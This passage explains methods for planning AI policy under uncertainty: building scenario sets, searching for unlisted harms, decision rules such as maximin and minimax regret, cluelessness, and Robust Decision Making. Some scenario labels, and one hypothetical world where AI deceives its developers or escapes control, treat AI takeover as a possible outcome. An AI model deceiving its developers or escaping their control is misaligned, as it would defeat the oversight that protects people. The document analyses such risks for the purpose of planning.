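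Researchers have published much less about routes to success than about routes to disaster. Some of the routes to success they describe are possible only in particular futures, such as those in which safety turns out to be technically easy. Avoiding catastrophe may still leave people in a good but flawed future, so a planner who wants the set to include a near-best future must also work backwards from that outcome.

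### Cutting down the combinations

Adding factors soon produces more combinations than anyone can consider. Ten factors with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations. Reading about each for one minute would take more than 18 years without a break. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through every combination of at most about four to six factors, depending on how many values each can take.

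One solution is to study each factor separately. Hua and Belfield, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, studied how well EU competition law would remain effective as AI developed. Their five factors had 18 values in total, which could be combined in 486 ways, so they assessed the law against the values of one factor at a time. This made the job manageable but left out most of the interactions between factors.

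Morphological analysis keeps some of those effects by checking whether pairs of values can occur together. Ten factors with five values each make 45 pairs of factors, each with 25 pairs of values, so planners make 1,125 judgements instead of nearly ten million. Ruling out one pair of values removes all 390,625 combinations that contain it. If planners ruled out one pair in five at random, only about 425 combinations would remain on average. Real exclusions aren't random, and some contradictions appear only when three factors are considered together, but checking pairs can leave few enough combinations for planners to examine.

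Planners can then group the remaining combinations. Kilian and colleagues began with 14 factors, which could combine in 15,116,544 ways. They asked experts to forecast each factor and used a computer to find four scenarios that reflected clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios can be only as accurate as the experts' forecasts. The method could also leave out a future that few experts expect, even if planners most need to prepare for it.

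### From 25 factors to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations published a detailed account of how it built its July 2025 set of scenarios. Its team started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about investment, international agreements or safety research, and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash, for example, because that would matter mainly by making a treaty or a halt in AI progress more likely. It also dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

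The team turned the nine factors into yes-or-no questions:

- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster?
- Are safeguards good enough to prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to make AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
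- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can the public download a very powerful model?
- Have the US and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to win an AI race?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, made a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful AI?

Thresholds make the answers clear but hide differences of degree. If AI made research 2.9 times faster, the answer to the second question would still be "no".

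Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and explained four exclusions:

- There is no arms race without automated AI research, because governments would not see enough at stake.
- Without automated research, a failure to align AI with its developer's goals is not important enough for a separate scenario.
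- Without an international agreement, no developer is a year ahead of everyone else while the US leads China by less than a year.
- Powerful downloadable models appear only in futures where people misuse them on a large scale.

Those four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team reduced these to about ten by deciding which futures were similar and which mattered most to policymakers. Another team could apply the same rules to the same nine questions and end up with different scenarios.

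The exclusions are open to question. The third holds only if the front-runner isn't Chinese. If a Chinese developer were two years ahead of everyone, it would be a clear front-runner, and the leading American developer would still be "less than 1 year ahead" of it. The fourth deliberately leaves out a case the team thought might well occur, in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse. The team left it out because misuse seemed more relevant to policy and the set had to stay small. A government that used the set to decide whether to ban such models would therefore see too little of what it might lose by banning them.

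The team wrote each story year by year. Some stories share an opening and then split at a particular event. The team invited twenty experts to comment, none of whom worked directly for industry. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but feedback convinced it that a long standoff was also plausible, so it wrote both endings. The five finished scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings.

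The Centre for Future Generations has five scenarios, but its two headline questions, about speed and concentration, make a grid with only four cells, so at least two scenarios must share a cell. The grid helps readers navigate the scenarios, but it could not have produced all five.

The team also gave each scenario numbers. For example, the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Takeoff. These figures make the scenarios easier to compare, but the team chose them to fit the stories, so they aren't evidence for any of them. The team considered giving each scenario a probability but decided not to. It stopped adding new material in April 2025, so anyone using the scenarios now should first replace their events for 2025 and 2026 with what happened.

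### What the published sets leave out

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in March 2025 for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the five scenarios discussed at the workshop. They combine three factors: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it and how many developers are in the lead. The table compares these scenarios with two other sets. The placements are approximate because none of the three sets uses the table's outcome classes.

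| Outcome class | Centre for Future Generations | Aaronson and Barak | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Perhaps "Loss of Control" | Paperclipalypse | "Rogue ASI" (uncontrollable superintelligence) |
| Dystopian lock-in | "Silicon Blackmail", if permanent | AI-Dystopia, if permanent | "Hyperpower" (one actor controls the only superintelligence) |
| Limited change | "A Bright Winter" | AI-Fizzle | "AI Stall", in part |
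| Good but flawed | Perhaps "The Agent Economy" | Futurama | No clear match |
| Near-best | Perhaps "Licensed Utopia" | Singularia | None |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose scenarios that would reveal neglected security risks, so their set omits the good end of the range. That is reasonable for a security workshop, but a government that used only this set could not weigh the dangers a policy prevents against the benefits it delays.

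Limited change also gets little attention, although many economists take it seriously. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include a scenario in which AI progress stalls, mainly to mark one end of the range of outcomes. They think today's AI would probably transform the world to an unprecedented extent even if it never improved. The Centre for Future Generations holds that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". Its scenario "A Bright Winter" comes closest, since by 2029 many people regard AI as just another tool. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats a long stagnation as plausible but doesn't develop it in detail. A planner using these sources should add a scenario in which firms adopt AI slowly and growth barely changes.

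Aaronson and Barak cover all five classes, but they deliberately describe extremes and accept that the real future may be a mixture. A reader called Malcolm S thought they had left out a world that changes quickly and dramatically, for better and worse, so that people disagree about whether it has improved. Such a world could be the hardest to govern, because voters would not agree on what needed fixing.

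Most of the stories also end too early to show the outcome. Plateau runs to 2029, "Loss of Control" runs to 2032, and the CIGI scenarios describe 2030. To connect such a story with a long-run outcome, a planner has to judge whether people could still reverse the situation at the end of the story.

Agreement among the sets is weak evidence that they have found the right factors. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Cass-Beggs, da Mota, Kokotajlo and people from Convergence Analysis, among other experts. Any blind spot these people share may appear in several sets.

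### Harms nobody has listed

Every method so far starts with factors that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to search for disasters that nobody has listed. It sorts events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those known only to God. The aim is to imagine more of the third kind before they happen. People tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

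Under the proposal, an agency writes a detailed story about a disaster, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the disaster is within a given period and how much damage it would do. The underwriters also revise their estimates when real disasters occur. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and repeats the process with a new story. The most useful stories describe causes in detail and include points where a different action would have prevented the disaster, so they also suggest precautions.

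A simple way to estimate the expected annual loss is to multiply how often each kind of event happens by its average cost, then add the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-assisted cyberattacks happen once every two years and cost 1 billion dollars each. The expected loss is 0.5 billion dollars a year. Now suppose somebody imagines a power grid failure that would cost 400 billion dollars, and underwriters give it a 0.5 per cent chance each year. That adds 2 billion dollars a year, so an analyst who counted only past events would have reported a fifth of the total.

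Carpenter and colleagues argue that the writers and the underwriters should work independently. People who have just written a vivid disaster scenario may overestimate its probability. A separate estimate can correct this, so the process can reduce alarm as well as complacency.

The main precedent for the proposal is a US programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack, specified down to the street corner, the hour and the wind direction. It doesn't ask them to estimate the attack's probability. Insurers can work out what a given attack would cost because they know what property they cover, but that doesn't help them estimate how often an unprecedented AI disaster will occur. The precedent therefore supports asking insurers to estimate losses, but not the harder part of the proposal, which is asking them to estimate probabilities.

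A scenario as detailed as an attack on a particular corner at a particular hour has almost no chance of happening. Underwriters therefore need to estimate the probability of the whole family of similar attacks, or the total across scenarios will be far too low. They also need to keep the families from overlapping, which would make the total too high. This process identifies only harms, so planners who use it should search for unexpected benefits in a similar way, or their set of scenarios will be skewed towards disaster.

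### What the field lacks

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models mostly drafted under the direction of RAND researchers, finds the field immature. Developers often train systems in ways that raise scores on public tests without improving general ability. Small teams build the most influential forecasting models, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results.

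The review finds no well-tested model of how AI's capabilities affect society, which is the most serious gap for scenario writers. Computer scientists do most of the forecasting, although economists and people who study organisations know more about how firms adopt technology. A scenario may therefore combine careful estimates of computing power with a guess about how many people will lose their jobs.

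Most forecasts also don't show how a policy would change the result. A 20 per cent chance of losing control of AI is of little help to the officials considering a licence, who need to know the chance with and without it. The review recommends asking forecasters such conditional questions, and using scenarios to find them. The officials could identify the point in each scenario where the licence would matter most and ask forecasters how much difference it would make.

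The review also compares AI scenarios with military contingencies. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be serious, even if they think it unlikely. According to the review, preparing for hard cases often produces tools that help in easier ones. That seems right for inspectors who can test AI systems, but an emergency power to close every data centre could help a cartel destroy its rivals.

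### Errors in composing a set

Readers who see three scenarios in a row often take the middle one for the forecast. In the three-by-three grid, the centre cell has AGI arriving in about 20 years and safety being moderately difficult. It is in the centre only because of the other values chosen. If Korinek had considered five, ten and 20 years, the middle value would have been ten. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns against basing plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable.

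Planners can reduce this error by avoiding labels such as "base case" and by not listing the scenarios from best to worst. Using an even number of scenarios removes the middle one, though readers may still blend the two closest to the middle. Refusing to give probabilities, as the Centre for Future Generations did, doesn't prevent the error, because readers will supply their own. Convergence Analysis accepts that when a strategy works in only some scenarios, planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely. It is safer to write the scenarios first, so that their probabilities don't determine which ones get written, and then publish a range of probabilities alongside them.

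Two stories that contain the same events and differ only in whether the writer approves are one scenario, and the disagreement belongs in the values that people give to outcomes. Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak accept that some people could call a future Futurama while others called the same future AI-Dystopia. A planner can test whether two scenarios are distinct by removing every approving or disapproving word and checking whether any facts still differ. AI-Dystopia would count as a separate scenario if it specified, for instance, that soldiers and police can no longer refuse orders because machines have replaced them.

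Critics object that extreme scenarios, whether of apocalypse or redemption, also draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing, such as fraud, surveillance and unfair decisions about who gets a job or a loan. The RAND review makes the practical objection that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and that badly designed early rules can concentrate power in a few large companies.

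The usual reply is that ordinary and extreme harms are connected. Convergence Analysis gives the example of AI-generated misinformation, which isn't an existential catastrophe but could weaken society's ability to respond to one. A smaller accident could instead strengthen that ability by warning people in time. This connection is a good reason for planners to include ordinary harms in extreme scenarios, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because losing your savings to AI-assisted fraud is a real harm whether or not it affects the chance of extinction.

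The critics have a fair point about how planners choose what to include. The Centre for Future Generations dropped job losses from its core factors and deliberately left out much of the day-to-day disruption. Its "Decentralised Mayhem" ending does include some ordinary harms, such as ransomware attacks on shops and local governments, and older people losing touch with a digital world they can't trust. Planners can go further by recording who loses work, money or privacy in every scenario, including those that end well. In the licence example, this might show that the rule protects people from a runaway AI but not from fraud, which would need a separate law.

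## Choosing a rule for comparing plans

Once officials have a set of scenarios, they can work out how well each plan would do in each one. Usually no plan does best in all of them, so they need a rule for weighing a good result in one scenario against a bad result in another. Reasonable rules can favour different plans even when everyone agrees on the facts.

Suppose a government can let developers keep building more powerful AI, let them continue only when their systems pass set tests, or stop them. It considers one world where AI is hard to control, another where control is feasible but power concentrates in a few hands, and a third where change is gradual. The table scores each plan from 0 (extinction) to 100 (a near-best future).

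| Plan (all figures invented) | Control is hard | Power concentrates | Change is gradual | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press ahead | 0 | 40 | 90 | 71 | 0 | 60 |
| Proceed past tests | 30 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Stop | 60 | 45 | 35 | 39.5 | 35 | 55 |

The expected values assume probabilities of 10, 20 and 70 per cent for the three worlds, in that order. Pressing ahead has the highest expected value, stopping has the best worst-case result, and proceeding past tests has the smallest maximum regret.

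With different payoffs, each rule could favour a different plan. If proceeding past tests scored 81 instead of 75 when change is gradual, it would have the highest expected value. If stopping scored 25 instead of 35 when change is gradual, proceeding past tests would have the best worst-case result. If pressing ahead scored 35 instead of 0 when control is hard, it would have the smallest maximum regret.

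Officials can discard some plans before choosing a rule. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. A slower version of the testing plan that scored 30, 60 and 70 would be dominated, because the original matches it in two worlds and beats it in the other. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports near-consensus that planners should drop dominated plans. None of the three plans in the table dominates another. Dominitz and Manski find that there are reasonable rules for choosing among such plans, but no single best one.

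The table also assumes that the government's choice doesn't affect which world it is in. If pressing ahead would make power more likely to concentrate, the officials should estimate separate odds for each plan.

### The main rules

The *expected value* of pressing ahead is (0.1 × 0) + (0.2 × 40) + (0.7 × 90), or 71. Choosing the plan with the highest expected value accounts for every result and how likely it is, and it does well on average over many separate decisions. Nobody can repeat a decision about extinction, though, so the case for using expected value here rests on the principle that larger or more likely consequences should count for more.

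The rule requires probabilities, and planners may not trust their estimates. The philosopher John Broome advises policymakers to use their best guesses anyway and "do [their] best with probabilities and values", as Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) report in *Tough enough?*. They worry that a plan that looks best under one set of probabilities may be disastrous under another that fits the evidence equally well.

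*Maximin* means choosing the plan whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are 0, 30 and 35, so a planner using maximin would stop development. The rule can be used without knowing the odds, and it guarantees a minimum, but it can mean giving up much better results. Stopping raises the minimum by only 5 units compared with proceeding past tests, and gives up 40 units if change is gradual. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 review of climate-economy models, finds maximin often too conservative for this kind of reason.

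The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar complaint in 1951 and suggested what became known as *minimax regret*. Regret is the gap between a plan's result in a world and the best result any plan could have achieved there. The best results in the table's three worlds are 60, 60 and 90. Pressing ahead therefore has regrets of 60, 20 and 0, proceeding past tests has 30, 0 and 15, and stopping has 0, 15 and 55. The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is proceeding past tests, with a largest regret of 30.

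Infrastructure planners often use minimax regret under the name "least worst regret". According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), they like it because it is cautious and needs no probabilities. It can still lead to a very different choice from maximin. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) gives an example in which maximin selects one policy and minimax regret selects the other.

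*Satisficing* means setting a minimum and accepting any plan that meets it in every world. With a minimum of 30, both stopping and proceeding past tests qualify. With a minimum of 35, only stopping does, and with 40, no plan does. When no plan qualifies, the planner can choose the one that meets the minimum in the widest range of circumstances. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this "robust satisficing". With a minimum of 50, proceeding past tests meets it in two worlds and each of the other plans in only one.

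Satisficing suits a government that has promised its citizens a certain level of safety and cares less about how far it exceeds that level. But someone has to choose the minimum and decide how to count worlds. With a minimum of 45, stopping and proceeding past tests each meet it in two of the three worlds. If an official splits "control is hard" into two worlds, one where AI deceives its developers and one where they lose track of it, stopping wins three to two. Splitting "change is gradual" instead makes proceeding past tests win by the same margin. Counting worlds treats them as equally likely, so the result depends on probabilities that nobody has stated.

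There is also little evidence about how well robust satisficing works over long periods. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the planning tools built around it are too new for anyone to have seen their long-run effects. Existing studies cover how people use the tools and what they think of them.

### Using a range of probabilities

A planner who has some evidence about the odds, but not enough for a single set of numbers, can calculate expected values under every forecast that seems credible. Suppose three advisers give these invented forecasts:

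| Forecast (all figures invented) | Odds of the three worlds | Press ahead | Proceed past tests | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 5%, 15%, 80% | 78 | 70.5 | 37.75 |
| Middle | 10%, 20%, 70% | 71 | 67.5 | 39.5 |
| Worried | 40%, 20%, 40% | 44 | 54 | 47 |

Under the *maximality* rule, a plan is acceptable unless some other plan has a higher expected value on every forecast. Proceeding past tests has a higher expected value than stopping on all three forecasts, so stopping is unacceptable. Pressing ahead and proceeding past tests each have the highest expected value on at least one forecast, so both are acceptable, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. A stricter rule that accepted only a plan that is best on every forecast would reject every plan here.

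A more cautious planner can choose the plan whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values are 44 for pressing ahead, 54 for proceeding past tests and 37.75 for stopping, so this rule favours proceeding past tests. It applies maximin to forecasts instead of worlds, so unlike ordinary maximin, it takes into account how likely the worst world is. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, objects that the rule makes people act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, which rationality may permit but surely doesn't require.

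Maximality has a different weakness, which Mogensen illustrates with a pair of bets. One pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if the probability of the claim could be anywhere from low to high, a person following maximality may turn down each bet in turn and miss the sure gain. Governments can avoid this mistake by judging related policies together. For example, a fund for AI research and a fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI might each look doubtful alone but be a safe choice together.

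Mogensen and Thorstad compare the forecasts to voters. If each forecast votes only for its best plan, pressing ahead wins by two votes to one. If each can approve every plan with an expected value of at least 50, proceeding past tests wins by three votes to two. This second method, approval voting, also prevents similar plans from splitting the vote. In their example of vote splitting, 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If a second version of the combined policy is added to the ballot and its supporters divide evenly, the tax wins with 40 per cent.

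A planner who counts forecasts like this seems to be giving them equal weight. But anyone who can weight the forecasts can average them, which brings back a single set of odds. With equal weights, the expected value is 64.3 for pressing ahead and 64 for proceeding past tests. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that the forecasts need not be rival guesses at one correct answer. If the evidence supports no exact number, the count only measures how widely the evidence supports a plan. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade.

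### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

A possibility that almost nobody believes in can determine a plan's expected value if the stakes are large enough. Suppose a lobbyist claims that stopping AI has a one-in-a-million chance of securing a future worth 100 million units. Counting this possibility adds 100 to the expected value of stopping, raising it from 39.5 to about 139.5, which is higher than any other plan's.

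Some published estimates have the same structure. Mogensen cites Bostrom's calculation that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, on a conservative estimate of how many people could live in the future. If there is even a 1 per cent chance of a much larger future population that includes digital minds, a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more.

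One reply is to limit how much any outcome can be worth. If the best possible future were worth 100, the lobbyist's claim would add at most 0.0001 to the expected value of stopping. But the limit works only if ordinary good futures are worth a reasonable fraction of that 100. If they are worth only 0.00001, the tiny chance of the best future still outweighs them.

Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This can go badly wrong if planners apply the threshold to each danger separately. They could divide a 1 per cent danger into 10,000 dangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and then ignore all of them. They should combine related dangers before deciding what to ignore.

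The better answer is to ask what the tiny probability is based on. Nobody has evidence that the lobbyist's chance is one in a million rather than one in a billion, or that pressing ahead doesn't have an equal chance of securing the same wonderful future. A rule that cuts a 10 per cent extinction risk to 9.99 per cent also makes only a small change, but the danger is large and inspectors may be able to explain how the rule reduces it. Expected value is a reasonable guide in that case, and most of the argument about AI concerns risks that many researchers put well above one in a million.

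### The worst case and the precautionary principle

Maximin compares plans only by their worst results. Suppose the officials add a world in which another country builds an uncontrollable AI and everyone dies whatever this government does. Every plan's worst result is now 0, so maximin can't rank them. If proceeding past tests scored 1 in that world, maximin would favour it because of that one point, even if it did terribly in every other world. Minimax regret is less easily distorted. When every plan scores 0 in a world, no plan has any regret there, so adding that world doesn't change the ranking.

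The planner could break the tie by comparing the second-worst results, which are 0, 30 and 35, so stopping would rank first again. That still wouldn't distinguish a plan with a 1 per cent chance of extinction from one with a 50 per cent chance. Every realistic plan for AI leaves some chance of extinction, so a planner needs at least rough odds. The lowest expected value across several forecasts is a more useful cautious measure.

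Maximin is easiest to defend when the odds are unknown, the worst results are intolerable and people care little about anything above the guaranteed minimum. Planning for AI may meet the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful, because AI might cure diseases that people are dying from now.

Many people's instinct about AI is closer to the *precautionary principle*, which is best known from environmental policy. Its weak form is that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for putting off affordable precautions, and someone using any of the rules above could agree with that. Its strong form is that nobody may begin a potentially dangerous activity until they have shown that it is safe. The strong form often leads to the same choices as maximin.

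The usual objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that stopping AI development is dangerous too. Patients may die waiting for treatments, and a less careful country may build the technology first. If any serious possible harm is enough to rule out a plan, the principle rules out both stopping and continuing.

Its defenders can answer this objection by limiting the principle to harms that are permanent for everyone. Extinction is such a harm, but a delay usually isn't, because humanity can still get the benefits later. People who die in the meantime lose those benefits permanently, though, so this only partly answers the objection. A milder way to apply the principle is to let development proceed only if it passes tests. Like the strong form, this requires developers to provide evidence of safety, but it gives them a way to earn permission.

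### Regret and plans nobody would choose

Adding a plan that nobody wants can change which plan has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash programme that scores 90 if control is hard and 10 in each of the other worlds (these figures are also invented). The best achievable score when control is hard rises from 60 to 90, which adds 30 to every existing plan's regret in that world. The largest regret is now 60 for proceeding past tests, 90 for pressing ahead and 80 for the crash programme. It is still 55 for stopping, so stopping now has the smallest maximum regret. The scores for stopping and testing have not changed, and the crash programme has an expected value of only 18.

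A defender of minimax regret could reply that people learn from the programme that they could do much better in the dangerous world than they had thought, so the testing plan misses a bigger opportunity. This reply has some force if the government could adopt the programme. But accepting it also lets a lobby group that wants to stop AI cheat by proposing a showy plan just to make testing look worse.

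Under minimax regret, adding or removing a losing plan can change which plan wins. Officials can guard against this by listing the plans before anyone scores them and including only plans they would be willing to adopt. They can then remove each losing plan in turn and recalculate. If the winner changes, they should publish that result and not claim that minimax regret settled the choice.

Changing the list of plans can also change which ones maximality accepts. If the only plans were pressing ahead and stopping, both would be acceptable under the three forecasts, because stopping does better on the worried one. Adding the testing plan makes stopping unacceptable. This change is easier to justify than the change in the regret ranking, because testing beats stopping on every forecast.

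A government with well-supported odds can reasonably use expected value, perhaps giving extra weight to bad results if its citizens are risk-averse. If credible forecasts disagree, it should compare the plans under each forecast and be especially wary of any plan that does very badly under one of them. In the example, this favours proceeding only after tests are passed, but partly because the invented payoffs make that plan a good compromise. A real testing regime could be both too slow to keep most of the benefits and too weak to catch the danger, in which case no rule should favour it.

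### Cluelessness about the far future

All of these rules require a rough estimate of how well a plan would turn out. People may not be able to make one if most of what matters lies in the far future. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two versions of this problem.

In the simple version, tiny actions have huge effects that nobody can foresee. Helping an elderly woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That can change which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a dictator. These effects don't reliably cancel out. If each of a million independent effects were equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total would typically be hundreds of units from zero.

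Greaves argues that such possibilities shouldn't affect anyone's decision. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two cancel out when we compare expected values, so the decision can rest on the foreseeable benefit to the woman.

In the complex version, there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is donating money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, so a donor can't assume that they cancel out.

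AI policy has the same structure. Research that makes AI easier to control could prevent extinction. It could also make AI more profitable, leading developers to build dangerous systems sooner, or help a dictator control the systems that keep him in power. Each effect is plausible, and there is no agreed method for comparing them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails, which would make even the simple cases troubling.

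Mogensen reaches the uncomfortable conclusion that maximality permits a donor to grant a sick child's wish instead of buying bed nets, if the wish does better on some reasonable forecast. Granting a wish costs one American charity about $7,500 on average, while charity evaluators estimated in 2018 that bed nets could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The nets seem obviously better on these figures, but either donation might also slightly change the risk of human extinction, in a direction nobody knows, and even a minute change could outweigh the life saved.

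He has similar doubts about work aimed directly at the far future, including efforts to reduce the danger from AI. There is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims, and nobody can wait thousands of years to find out. He therefore expects that maximality won't require anyone to support this work.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because the rule still allows people to reduce AI risk, even though it doesn't require them to. Mogensen also admits that he can't prove people's probabilities should be spread so widely, and he is inclined to believe the usual charity rankings are right.

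Greaves offers a partial reply. Choosing a career, having children and going to war all involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, yet most people decide without feeling paralysed. Perhaps they should treat decisions about the far future the same way. But someone choosing a career mainly cares about the next few decades and can learn from people who made the same choice, whereas nobody has seen how a policy on superintelligence turns out after a million years.

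*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) proposes judging decisions by how people make them instead of by results they can't foresee. It can be rational to follow a simple procedure that suits the available evidence, even if it leaves out the far-future effects that matter most. For example, a government might compare plans by their effects over the next 50 years. This explains how someone can act reasonably without knowing the long-term results, but it doesn't show that the action will improve the far future.

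A government's most convincing answer is that it doesn't have to base its decision on the far future. Extinction would kill everyone alive, and officials have a duty to prevent that whatever happens in a million years. Someone who cares only about the total good across all time can't give this answer, because the foreseeable lives saved are a small part of an unknown total. Saving one extra life would make one of two exactly equal plans better, but it usually won't settle the choice between plans that nobody can compare.

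### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Greaves describes cluelessness about effects that people can name. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that, for people who want to do the most good for everyone, many of the futures that matter haven't occurred to anyone. He calls this *unawareness*. Unawareness is a problem for every rule in this section, because a planner has to list the possible worlds before filling in the table. Dominitz and Manski add that probabilities have to total 100 per cent, so discovering a new world means taking probability away from the old ones.

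As a remedy, DiGiovanni proposes a version of expected value that includes unknown outcomes. People usually imagine a future only in broad terms, such as "AI goes well", which covers a vast number of detailed futures with different values. Under his proposal, they would calculate a plan's value for every plausible way of filling in those details, which gives a range instead of a single number. He argues that the ranges for different plans will be too wide to compare, so these altruists should suspend judgement about which plan is better.

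The width of the ranges depends on how much the missing worlds could matter. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the true world isn't in the table, that any plan could score from 0 to 100 in such a world, and that the known worlds keep their relative odds.

| Plan (all figures invented) | From known worlds | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press ahead | 56.8 | 56.8 | 76.8 |
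| Proceed past tests | 54 | 54 | 74 |
| Stop | 31.6 | 31.6 | 51.6 |

Stopping does worse overall than both other plans, even if it gets the highest possible score in the unlisted world and the others get zero there. It is unclear whether pressing ahead or testing is better. If the chance of an unlisted world were 50 per cent, all three ranges would overlap and we could not use the table to rank the plans.

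DiGiovanni would probably object to the limit of 100, since the unknown effects might be far larger than anything in the table. The objection is serious for someone trying to maximise value across the whole future of the universe. It is weaker for a government that mainly aims to keep its citizens alive, free and reasonably well off, because there is a limit to how badly it can fail at those aims and officials know a good deal about what threatens them.

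Some critics reject ranges altogether. They argue that a planner should make a best guess, lower it if unknown outcomes are likely to make the plan worse than it looks, and keep it if there is no reason to adjust it in either direction. DiGiovanni answers that there are often reasons to adjust it in both directions and no way to tell which are stronger. New considerations have also reversed people's conclusions before, so he doesn't trust even a careful guess to be better than chance.

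This disagreement is unresolved, but suspending judgement wouldn't favour leaving things as they are, because doing nothing also has unknown effects on the far future. A government that can't tell whether a safety law would improve that future can't tell whether having no law would be better for it either. Officials would still have to choose, and they could still reject a plan because it would probably kill the people they serve.

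## Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

In the previous section, letting developers continue only when their systems pass tests looked like a good compromise, but that result depended on invented scores that happened to favor it. An official who likes a plan should look for the assumptions that would make it fail, and then decide whether to change it. Researchers at RAND have developed a method for this called Robust Decision Making.

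### Robust Decision Making

Policy analysts often predict the future and then look for the best response to it. Robust Decision Making works in the opposite direction, starting with a plan and searching for the futures that would defeat it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The people involved in the decision set out their goals, the plans they are considering and the things they are unsure about.
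2. Analysts run the plans through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the runs where a plan succeeds from those where it fails.
4. The group looks for ways to fix the weakness and weighs what each would cost against what it would gain.

The group then revises the plan and repeats the cycle until it finds one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. A revision can make the plan work better under dangerous conditions or make those conditions less likely.

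The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, used the method to check its 2005 plan. The plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent, and it did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases running to 2030, with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's success in recycling. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

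The analysts varied six factors, and the high costs came from a combination of three: rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the amount soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If even one of these doesn't happen, the plan should do fairly well.

The agency could keep the same early investments but compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency adopted it, along with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Making every improvement on the list immediately would have prevented almost all the failures, but would have been harder to carry out.

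The 200 cases covered what might happen, and nobody had to agree on how likely each one was, so the original plan's failure in 120 of them doesn't mean it had a 60 per cent chance of failing. Even ratepayers who doubted climate change could accept that the plan would fail if those three things happened together. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

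### What AI planners lack

The water study needed a model that could calculate costs from assumptions about rainfall. Planners have no comparable model that they trust to estimate the chance of extinction, lock-in or a good future under a given AI policy.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic simulation that anyone can run online, is perhaps the closest existing tool for testing when a plan would fail. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which allow AI to do more kinds of work. Output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more AI. Users can change assumptions such as how much computing power full automation would need. Epoch AI suggests extending the model to study taxes, subsidies and labour laws. But the model tracks economic quantities such as consumption and investment, and it assumes that a single benevolent planner decides how to use everyone's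 resources. It therefore can't show whether competing companies would cut corners on safety or whether a treaty would hold.

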